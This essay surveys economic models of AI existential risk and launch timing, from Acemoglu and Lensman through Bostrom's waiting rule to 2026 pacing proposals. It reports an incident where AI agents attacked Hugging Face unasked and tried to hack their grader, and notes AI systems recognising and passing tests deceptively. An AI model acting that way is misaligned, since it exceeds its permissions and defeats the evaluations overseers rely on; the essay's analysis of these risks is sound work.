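Private firms move too quickly in this model because they count only the damage that falls on them. They may also adopt the technology in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A tax tailored to each sector would correct this, whereas a single tax would slow everyone down without changing the order of adoption. If tailored taxes are impractical, a government can let low-risk sectors choose freely and keep the technology out of high-risk ones until it has a better record. The government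 would need some idea in advance of which uses are dangerous, such as the list of high-risk uses in the European Union's AI Act.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's main model, the technology improves and people learn whether it is dangerous as time passes, even if no sector has adopted it. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable for many kinds of misuse, which can come to light before a technology is widespread. They also say that early use might increase the risk, or might teach people how to use the technology safely, in which case trying it in a few places could be better than waiting.

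Decades without a disaster would be less reassuring if dangerous systems appeared only near the end of that period, because a safe year with today's chatbots is weak evidence about the safety of a system that can run a laboratory. The model is also about adoption, so it supports restrictions on deployment much more directly than limits on development. Keeping AI out of schools and hospitals would not contain a system that escaped during training.

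### When standing still is dangerous

Acemoglu and Lensman find slow adoption attractive partly because they treat the old technology as safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) instead assume that dangerous technologies already exist, and conclude that faster progress often makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run.

They separate state risk, the danger of living with technologies that exist, from transition risk, the danger of developing new ones. Living with nuclear weapons is a state risk, and a laboratory experiment that might release a new pathogen is a transition risk. Suppose that humanity has to get through a dangerous period before it reaches safety. The effect of moving twice as fast depends on where the danger comes from:

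| Source of danger | Total risk at normal speed | Total risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year for 20 years | 18% | 10% |
| Ten steps with a 2% risk each, at any speed | 18% | 18% |
| Ten steps, with the risk of each rising to 3% if people hurry | 18% | 26% |

On state risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if the yearly danger never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen eventually, however fast technology advances. If the danger does fall as technology advances, moving faster brings safety sooner. A society that stopped at today's technology would keep today's level of danger for ever.

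Technology could still make the world more dangerous at every step, so they need a reason to expect safety at the end. Their reason is wealth. In the model, A is the most that people could consume with current technology, and x is the share they actually consume, with the rest going to safety. The yearly danger is proportional to

A^α × x^β

The exponent α sets how much the danger rises as technology improves, and β sets how much it falls when people give up consumption. In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles what people could consume and they keep consuming the same amount, then x, the share of possible consumption they use, halves. The better technology doubles the danger and the lower x cuts it to a quarter, so overall it falls by half (2 × ¼ = ½).

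People will make this sacrifice if extra consumption is worth little enough to them. A rich society will therefore spend on safety when γ is high, the same condition that made Jones's planner cautious. When γ is above 1, the danger first rises with technology and later falls towards zero, and humanity may survive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists expect for pollution as countries get richer. When γ is 1 or less, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. It is also certain if β is no larger than α, because spending on safety then can't keep up with the danger unless consumption shrinks to nothing.

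The benefit of speed is modest in their example. If the danger today is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden leap forward of ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

They also caution that the result isn't a case against regulating risky technologies, since regulation is one of the main ways progress makes the world safer. If the danger comes from development itself, the effect of speed is unclear. They also assume that governments respond to risk as well as they can, which real governments may not.

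2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, presents the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* as a case against slowing down in general. But it also quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that there can be a limit to the safest speed if faster experimentation is more dangerous. They write in the paper's abstract that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high", which does not mean that the fastest possible rate is the safest.

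### Is it safe to wait?

Acemoglu and Lensman recommend patience, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner recommend speed, because they make different assumptions about whether the world is safe while it waits. With each year of waiting, people give up some output but gain information. If the existing technology is dangerous, they also face another chance of catastrophe.

Suppose the world faces a 0.1% yearly risk from sources other than AI, and a well-controlled advanced AI would remove it. Waiting ten years would then add about one percentage point of risk. If AI itself carries a 10% risk, waiting makes humanity safer only if people use the time to bring AI's risk below about 9%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* finds more generally that delay tends to lower total risk when AI is dangerous relative to other threats, and to raise it when those threats are greater.

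AI can contribute to both state risk and transition risk. In Gan's model, pausing development removes the danger of training a stronger system for as long as the pause lasts, but the danger from existing systems keeps building up. Stopping before a dangerous model exists is therefore much safer than stopping just after one is built.

The two papers also make recommendations about different things. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend slowing the spread of a technology whose quality keeps rising. Trammell and Aschenbrenner recommend speeding up all technology together, including vaccines and disease monitoring, and acknowledge that advancing only some technologies could make the world less safe. A government could follow both by funding research generously and keeping the riskiest uses of AI off the market. Neither paper recommends a policy for AI development in particular, which might bring new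 weapons sooner than new defences.

### Who is the planner?

All of these models, apart from Acemoglu and Lensman's account of private firms, have a single planner who weighs the benefits and risks for everyone. In reality, several companies and governments decide how fast to develop AI, and each may expect the others to go ahead whatever it does. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the risk depends on market structure, institutions and resource limits as well as on technical factors. A planner might accept a 5% risk but refuse a 10% risk, while companies in a race could end up taking the 10% risk even though all of them would prefer not to.

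The problem is especially serious for the idea that wealth buys safety. In the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft of the argument objected that countries, however rich, may pay for dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. Growiec and Prettner also note that a lack of coordination could prevent the Kuznets curve. They add that an advanced AI might underestimate the danger if its values became fixed before anyone realised that growth was raising the risk.

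Economists use an imaginary planner as a standard of comparison. Acemoglu and Lensman need one to measure how far private firms depart from the best path, and they use the difference to calculate how large a tax should be. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology lowers total risk only if policy failures are severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth, and they call for research on how bad such failures are. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the models more useful for finding faults in today's decisions than for predicting what a race will produce.

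### Risks that people did not agree to

Even if a planner existed and found that the average person would accept the gamble, many individuals wouldn't. Jones points out that poor people would accept more danger for higher living standards than rich people would, because extra consumption is worth more to them. In his switch-off model with γ at 2 and 10% growth, somebody who consumes half the US average should accept an annual extinction risk of 2%. The average American should refuse 2% but accept 1%, and somebody who consumes twice the average should refuse even 1%. All three would face the same risk because none of them could opt out.

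The figures for the value of a life come largely from the higher pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. Those workers have some choice about the risk, and employers have to offer enough to attract them. An AI company offers nothing to most of the people it may endanger. Jones also assumes that everyone's consumption rises at the same rate, so his model leaves out the question of whether the people who bear the risk will share the gains.

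A defender of cost-benefit analysis can answer that governments impose small risks without individual consent whenever they set a speed limit or a pollution standard. Requiring everyone's agreement would give the most cautious person on Earth a veto. Refusing to develop AI would also impose a risk on patients without their consent, because some might die for lack of medicines that AI could have discovered.

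Those points count against requiring unanimous consent, but a public decision still differs from a private one. Voters can replace the government that sets a speed limit, and people harmed by dangerous driving can often get compensation. After extinction, there would be nobody to compensate and no election in which to change course. Compensation would have to come beforehand, perhaps as a share of AI profits, and children and people in other countries would still have had no vote.

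Jones's planner regards a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of a random 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and Jones says that accounting for this could lower the cut-offs.

### Probabilities without a track record

There are no past AI catastrophes to estimate the odds from, and Jones says the annual risks of 1% and 2% in his simpler model are "completely made up". His main answer to this problem is his other model, which calculates the highest acceptable risk without an estimate of the actual risk. Readers can compare that limit with whatever estimate they find believable. At the discount rate in his main example, someone who puts the risk at 50% and takes γ to be 2 can reject the gamble even if AI brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate. They don't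 need to know whether the true risk is 40% or 60%.

The benefits have no track record either, but the cut-offs treat them as certain to arrive if humanity survives. Suppose AI is sure to bring 10% growth but has only a one-in-ten chance of halving the death rate. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk is then about 8%, compared with 29% if both benefits were certain. A company that promises to cure most diseases is in effect asking to take more risk, so the evidence for that promise deserves as much scrutiny as the evidence for the danger.

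Another approach is to look for a policy that works across a range of possible values. Gan's regulator wants to limit both the monthly danger from AI and the delay to its development without knowing how productive safety research will be. The regulator can guarantee these limits only if they hold for every level of productivity it can't rule out. Nobody could guarantee both if safety research might achieve nothing, so the regulator still needs evidence that productivity is above some minimum.

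Even a risk below the cut-off can be worth reducing further. Jones compares using AI with never using it, and says that it may be best to wait, or to invest in safety, until the risk can't be lowered any more. In his example with longer lives and γ at 2, a future with AI is worth about 458 if humanity survives, and a future without it is worth 325. With a 20% chance of extinction, using AI is still the better option, since 80% of 458 is about 366. Lowering the chance to 10% would raise the expected value to about 412, which more than doubles the gain over having no AI. If waiting could lower the risk, the choice would be between launch dates, which is how the philosopher Nick Bostrom models it.

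## How long is it worth waiting for safer AI?

How long it is worth waiting depends on whose interests count. An impersonal view includes people who may exist later, for whom humanity's survival matters far more than AI's early arrival. A person-affecting view counts only people who already exist, many of whom will die during a long delay. Bostrom took the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and argued that even an enormous delay is worthwhile if it slightly reduces existential risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counts only existing people and finds that launching superintelligence soon can be worthwhile, even with a high chance that it kills everyone.

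### Ten million years for one percentage point

The 2003 argument begins by estimating the loss from delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10 trillion stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though delay also loses potential future lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of those lives, while extinction loses all of them. If the opportunity lasts a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 1% of that time, or 10 million years. Bostrom's own figure is more than 10 million years.

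In the same paper, Bostrom gives a different answer for people who hold a person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from settling space, each existing person would lose about 40 years of life on average to extinction. He compares this loss to continuing tragedies such as poverty and disease, so preventing extinction is very important but not the only priority. If some people alive today might live long enough to benefit, speed matters too, because they could miss out by dying of old age while they wait as well as by dying in a catastrophe.

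### A patient facing risky surgery

The 2026 paper quantifies that choice. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play roulette are safe. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient, who will die before long without it.

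Suppose that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, its medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching when

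(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The limit is so high because of the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the share of the population that the launch is expected to kill. In an online forum comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader used this to attack the 97% limit. As in Jones's model, a 97% chance of killing everyone counts as no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

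In reply, Bostrom says the test only shows when life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97% risk acceptable would be highly misleading. He adds that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. The test is best read as an answer to people who claim that a much smaller risk would shorten the average life.

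### The waiting rule

People can also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. P is the current chance that a launch would kill everyone, and it falls at a rate of k a year. A successful launch is worth 1/m₁ years of life. Each further year of waiting then has three effects on a person's life expectancy:

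- They may die before the launch, which costs m₀ × (1 − P)/m₁ years.
- The launch becomes safer, which gains k × P/m₁ years.
- They live through the year of waiting, which gains 1 year.

People should stop waiting when the cost equals the two gains:

m₀(1 − P)/m₁ = kP/m₁ + 1

Solving for P gives the level of risk at which to launch:

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀)

With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and k at 0.1, this is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes about 9.5 years to fall to that level. The wait raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 900, but a fifth of the people alive at the start die before the launch.

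Appendix A of the paper has the same rule in the form of a launch date:

t = (1/k) × ln[P₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)]

P₀ is the initial risk. Bostrom's table gives 9.4 years for this example instead of 9.5 because he takes 10% to be the total fall over a year, which makes k about 0.105.

One commenter worried that people who repeated the calculation every year would always find that they should wait a few more years. That doesn't happen in this model, because the rule sets a level of risk at which to stop waiting, rather than a length of time to wait. After a year of safety progress, the remaining wait is a year shorter.

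The death rate is a bigger problem. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, or about 200 million of the world's 8 billion. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. The two rates differ because most people are far from old age, so their death rate is low now and will rise later. The rule depends on the death rate while people wait. With m₀ at 0.8%, they should launch when the risk from AI falls to about 7%, after 20 years. Because the death rate of people alive today will rise during the wait, the best wait is somewhere between 9.5 and 20 years. The waits in Bostrom's tables are therefore shorter than the actual number of deaths would justify.

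### Fast and slow safety progress

The best wait depends on how quickly the risk falls. The waits below are from Bostrom's table, and the launch levels come from the rule:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
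| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

The longest waits are justified when the starting risk is very high and each year brings a small but worthwhile improvement in safety. For example, if the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the formula gives a wait of 31 years. When progress is very slow, people gain little by waiting and some of them die in the meantime, whereas very fast progress means a short wait removes nearly all the risk.

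More safety research can therefore bring the launch forward. In the example with a 50% starting risk, doubling k, the rate at which risk falls, from 0.1 to 0.2 shortens the best wait from 9.5 years to 7.7. It also lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 11% and raises life expectancy from about 900 years to 1,040. Faster progress can also lengthen the wait. If the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once, whereas at 10% a year it is to wait more than nine years. People are still better off with the faster progress and longer wait than with the slow progress and immediate launch.

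### Impatience, better lives and caution

The calculation so far gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as this year. If people discount the future by 3% a year, on top of the chance of dying, most of the 1,400 years count for very little, and the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%.

Discounting can lead to a later launch or an earlier one. These are the best waits when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year:

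| Yearly discount rate | AI only lengthens life | AI also makes life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

If AI only lengthens life, its benefits come mostly in the distant future, so impatient people have less reason to risk their lives for them now. If AI also makes life better, some of the benefits start at once, and impatient people don't want to wait for them. But the prospect of a better life justifies launching sooner only up to a point, because it also gives people more reason to make sure they survive to enjoy it. With a 3% discount rate and a 10% yearly fall in risk, people should wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good life after the launch would be.

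People may also be cautious about gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining years on heads and kills them on tails. Bostrom models this caution by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before. In the version he bases on health research, a person would accept the coin toss only if heads multiplied their remaining life by about 2.6.

With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, this caution modestly lengthens the wait, from 6.7 years to 8.4. The planner would then launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone. Someone who finds that unacceptable either is much more cautious than Bostrom assumes or cares about something his model leaves out, such as the survival of humanity.

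### A pause after the system exists

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with their research. Later they run out of easy problems. Bostrom represents this with phases:

| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
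|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| First months with the system | 0.3 years | 70% |
| The following year | 1 year | 25% |
| The five years after that | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Later | No limit | 2% |

Suppose the system already exists and has a 50% chance of killing everyone if launched now. The risk falls to 35% after the first phase with the system and to 26% after the second. If it then falls by 5% a year, it will still be 20% after another five years. The best pause is 1.3 years, which ends just as progress slows. The best pause is less than four months if the starting risk is 5%, and more than six years if it is 80%.

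It can be worth hurrying to build a system that doesn't exist yet and then pausing before launch, advice that Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and safety research lowers it by 5% a year until then. If people could have the system immediately, their best plan would be to take it and pause for 1.3 years before launching. They would launch 3.7 years earlier than if development took the full five years and nobody paused at the end.

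The advice depends on the phases, which are assumed rather than measured. Many of the recommended pauses end exactly when a phase does, at 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. The 70% rate also relies partly on AI helping to make itself safe, and the misleading write-ups in Epoch AI's experiment give reason to doubt that this help would be reliable.

Hurrying is also dangerous if the pause doesn't happen. In the example, five years of ordinary safety research would lower the risk from 50% to 39%. A company that built the system at once and then had to launch it to stay ahead of a rival would take the full 50% risk. Bostrom acknowledges that leading companies are only a few months ahead of their competitors, which leaves little time for even the shorter pauses.

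The period just before launch may be dangerous in other ways, because systems almost as capable as the one awaiting launch could help people make weapons or destabilise governments. If this danger doubled the death rate during the pause, the best pause would be somewhat shorter. A medical breakthrough that cut the death rate to 1/1,400 before the launch would lengthen the best pause in the first example from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%.

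### Launching when the tests look good

Nobody will know the exact risk from a new system, so Bostrom also considers a policy of launching only when the test results are good enough. The planner starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Each time safety research lowers the risk by another fifth, researchers test the system. The chance that it fails equals its actual risk.

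The first test comes about two months after the system exists. By then the average estimate of the risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. Under Bayes' rule, the estimate then falls to about 24% if the system passes and rises to about 64% if it fails. A safe system soon builds up a good record and goes into use, while a dangerous one keeps failing and stays in the laboratory.

Testing can make the average wait longer or shorter than the best fixed pause. In the scenario where the system is five years away and safety progress is 5% a year, the average pause rises from 1.3 years to 3.2, and the average risk at launch falls from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, the average pause falls from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the risk at launch rises from 15% to 17%. People are better off with tests in every scenario, though by less than 4%. Bostrom attributes the small gain partly to his assumption that tests are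 infrequent and rather insensitive.

But the model also assumes that the most dangerous systems fail tests most often. A dangerous system that recognised tests, as some current systems do, might pass more often than a safe one, and its good record would make people more confident when they should be more worried. The policy therefore depends on research into tests that AI systems can't cheat, and on the people in charge being prepared to hold back a system that fails.

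### Why the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch

The best launch date is not the same for everyone. Applying the waiting rule to people with different life expectancies, with a starting risk of 50% and k at 0.1, gives:

| Years left to live without superintelligence | Acceptable risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | Less than a month |
| 20 | 33% | 4.2 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9.5 years |
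| 60 | 14% | 13 years |

Someone with ten years left may not live to see a safer launch, so they should accept a risk that a younger person would refuse. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that the model uses for life after superintelligence, and can wait a long time before ageing makes the risk worth taking. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, so they too should prefer an earlier launch if they consider only their own interests.

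Many people think a society should give extra weight to the interests of those who are worst off, a position philosophers call prioritarianism. This view favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor would count for more. Bostrom thinks the argument holds for poor countries even though their populations are younger, because people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

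The case for developing superintelligence sooner would be weaker if a life of about 70 years were already complete and further years added little. The old would then have little to gain from superintelligence, while the young could lose the years that would complete their lives. Bostrom disagrees. He argues that old age seems less worth having mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

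These differences could also distort the decision. Bostrom worries that the people who control the launch might always be neither very old nor very sick. Each generation of leaders could then have a personal reason to wait, and the launch might never happen.

### Existing people and the future of humanity

Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object most strongly to the way it considers only existing people. In the comments on the paper, Oliver Habryka compared this to planning for someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't mind killing others to do so. If only people alive today matter, and only AI can give them very long lives, then of course they should gamble on AI. If earlier generations had used the same reasoning to risk everything on a slim chance of immortality, we might not exist.

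Bostrom says he doesn't endorse this view as a complete account of what matters. He thinks it is worth studying as one part of a more complex position, and notes that his earlier papers treated the impersonal view the same way. He also argues that governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. For example, they spend far more on services for current voters than on managing nuclear waste, and they leave debts to their successors.

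Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. If everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, hardly any politician would call that a good outcome. That seems right, and even a little concern for future people can make the wait much longer. Another commenter reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Those people would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the chance of extinction would fall from about 19% to 6%.

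The waiting rule can also be adapted to the impersonal view. What matters then is whether humanity survives, so the yearly death rate gives way to b, the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI. Another year of waiting adds b × (1 − P) to the danger and removes k × P. If a successful launch ends the other dangers, the best time to launch is when

P = b/(b + k)

If b is 0.1% and k is 0.1, people should wait until the risk is about 1%. From a starting risk of 50%, that takes 39 years instead of 9.5. The two papers are less opposed than they look, because on either view people should compare the danger of launching with the danger of waiting. The waiting times differ because an individual is much more likely than humanity to die in any given year.

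### What people want for their children

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit criticised the paper even on its own terms, arguing that existing people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, including happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and a world they can understand. He also objected that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's wishes, since the model calculates the best date for an operation that many patients might refuse.

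Bostrom agrees that people have such wishes, but he thinks they might roughly cancel out. A grandparent may prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild, who has many years left, while the grandchild may want to hurry for the grandparent's sake. He says that a patient would normally make the final decision about surgery, and that working out the likely results can help the patient choose.

The reply about families is reasonable, but it doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom left that to a separate analysis of existential risk, which he says he may never write. Another commenter doubted that the wish is very strong, citing a survey in which people didn't see extinction as uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. But the wish doesn't have to be strong to matter, as the example of giving up 10% of life expectancy shows.

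The surgery comparison also leaves out the problem of consent, because a failed launch would kill people who had refused to take the risk.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for an early launch is weaker if people have other ways to live longer. Bostrom gives the example of people foreseeing that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. It might then be worth waiting 50 years for superintelligence, because most people would survive the wait. They would get 50 years of safety research, with less risk of death over that time than they now face in ten years.

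One commenter objected that the paper treats such a breakthrough as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. This is a fair criticism, since the main tables in effect assume it won't happen. In his replies, Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a slower approach to AI, but says there has been little so far. Weaker AI might speed up that work, which he considers another reason to pause late rather than early. The same possibility suggests spending more on medical AI that isn't superintelligent, which could provide some of the benefits without the risks of superintelligence.

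### Who would get the 1,400 years?

Commenters also questioned the figure of 1,400 years, which Bostrom says he chose somewhat arbitrarily to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. The exact figure makes little difference to how long it is best to wait. With a starting risk of 50% and k at 0.1, the best wait is about 11 years if people would live another 200 years and about 9 if they would live another million. But if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the wait would be about 20 years.

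Limiting who gets the treatment makes a bigger difference. Suppose that everyone bears the risk of the launch but only one person in ten gets 1,400 years, while the rest still have 40. Average life expectancy is then 176 years, and the highest risk worth taking to launch now rather than never falls from 97% to 77%. If one person in a hundred gets the treatment, that limit is about 25%. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires get it, average life expectancy rises by less than five hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking.

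The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. One commenter feared that whoever controlled a superintelligent system could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If some failures are worse than death, people should wait longer than the model implies. But Bostrom points out that a badly aligned system might not kill everyone, which would make failure less bad than the model assumes.

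### How a pause could do harm

All these calculations assume that somebody can choose a launch date and keep to it, but nobody has that much control. Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret programmes. A pause with an exemption for national security could turn AI research towards weapons.

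A pause could also create new risks. If companies stopped training new models for three years while the computing power available to them doubled every year, the first model they trained afterwards could use eight times as much as the last one before the pause. Nobody would have had the chance to learn from the models in between. A temporary pause might also become permanent, or governments might build a surveillance system to enforce it and then keep that system for other purposes.

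The danger of a pause depends on who pauses. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company using up its lead on safety work, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban could last longer than it should. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would prevent development from moving elsewhere, but would also be the hardest to end.

One commenter replied that many of these describe a pause that failed. A successful one would cover chips and algorithms as well as training, for example, so there would be no sudden jump at the end. But governments can't be sure a pause will succeed. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of the failures are, so his list is a reason to design a pause carefully rather than evidence that trying for one would make things worse. He also mentions that a failed campaign for a pause might still help, because governments that refuse to pause AI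 may agree to spend more on safety research.

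## Should frontier AI be slowed to give safety research time?

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to prepare ways of slowing frontier AI. By the end of November, Amodei had published two essays in favour of a slower pace, and Larsen and Dean had proposed a limit on the computing power that companies use for capability research. Two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had called for a pause. The proposals would delay very different things:

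| Proposal | What it would delay | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing yet | Everything |
| Amodei, September | Gains in capability, through agreements between companies and then between governments | Training and release, at a slower pace |
| Amodei, November | Using a much stronger model to build the next one, for perhaps 60 to 90 days | Selling that model, unless the government blocks it |
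| Larsen and Dean, November | Capability research | Safety research and service to customers, both with more chips |
| Sanders and Casar, September | Advanced AI development until a new agency has rules, and superintelligence permanently | Work on less advanced AI |

Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice. As a result, opponents attack plans that supporters don't endorse, and supporters promise benefits that pacing might not bring.

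### The employees' letter and Amodei's essays

The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They write that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI, but don't ask anyone to slow down now. Granting their request would cost about as much as a research programme and wouldn't delay any products.

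Amodei went further in September, giving two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack into the system that was grading their work. The incident did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, though that is a forecast from one case.

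Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from them. Today's models can do both, and he believes one or two extra years of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, Ord's argument from nearsightedness now favours direct research.

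Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without any human involvement or understanding. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version.

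Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these waits would gain:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are middle values from a model with very uncertain results. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. He uses his model to estimate that the six-week training delay Anthropic announced in November holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

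Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Much of their disagreement is about how quickly alignment research can succeed, which nobody has measured.

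### Moving computing power from research to customers

Larsen and Dean would slow capability research without switching off any chips. In their example, a company shifts its computing power like this:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used in training | 2% | 1% |
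| Safety filters | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In these illustrative figures, the two rows for customers add up to about 2.5 times as much computing power as before. Safety research gets about 2.75 times as much if its share of "other research" stays the same. Slower development therefore does not have to mean less deployment. A hospital could use today's models far more, perhaps at lower prices, but would wait longer for better ones.

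Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If a company's total computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, and the share used for research is cut from 64% to 15%, the company needs about 13 months to regain its earlier amount of research computing. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking control, and they want governments to use it to negotiate something more lasting.

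The plan depends on knowing what the chips are used for. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job, sort the jobs into capability research and other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean think extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capability research might be using 21%.

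Almost any other limit would need similar checks. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could break a rule about internal use of new models by running them on chips that nobody monitors.

A few months earlier, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had set out several other options. One would reserve at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, to discourage them from hiding capability research in that share. Another option would let companies use a model for AI research only if its training had ended perhaps nine months earlier.

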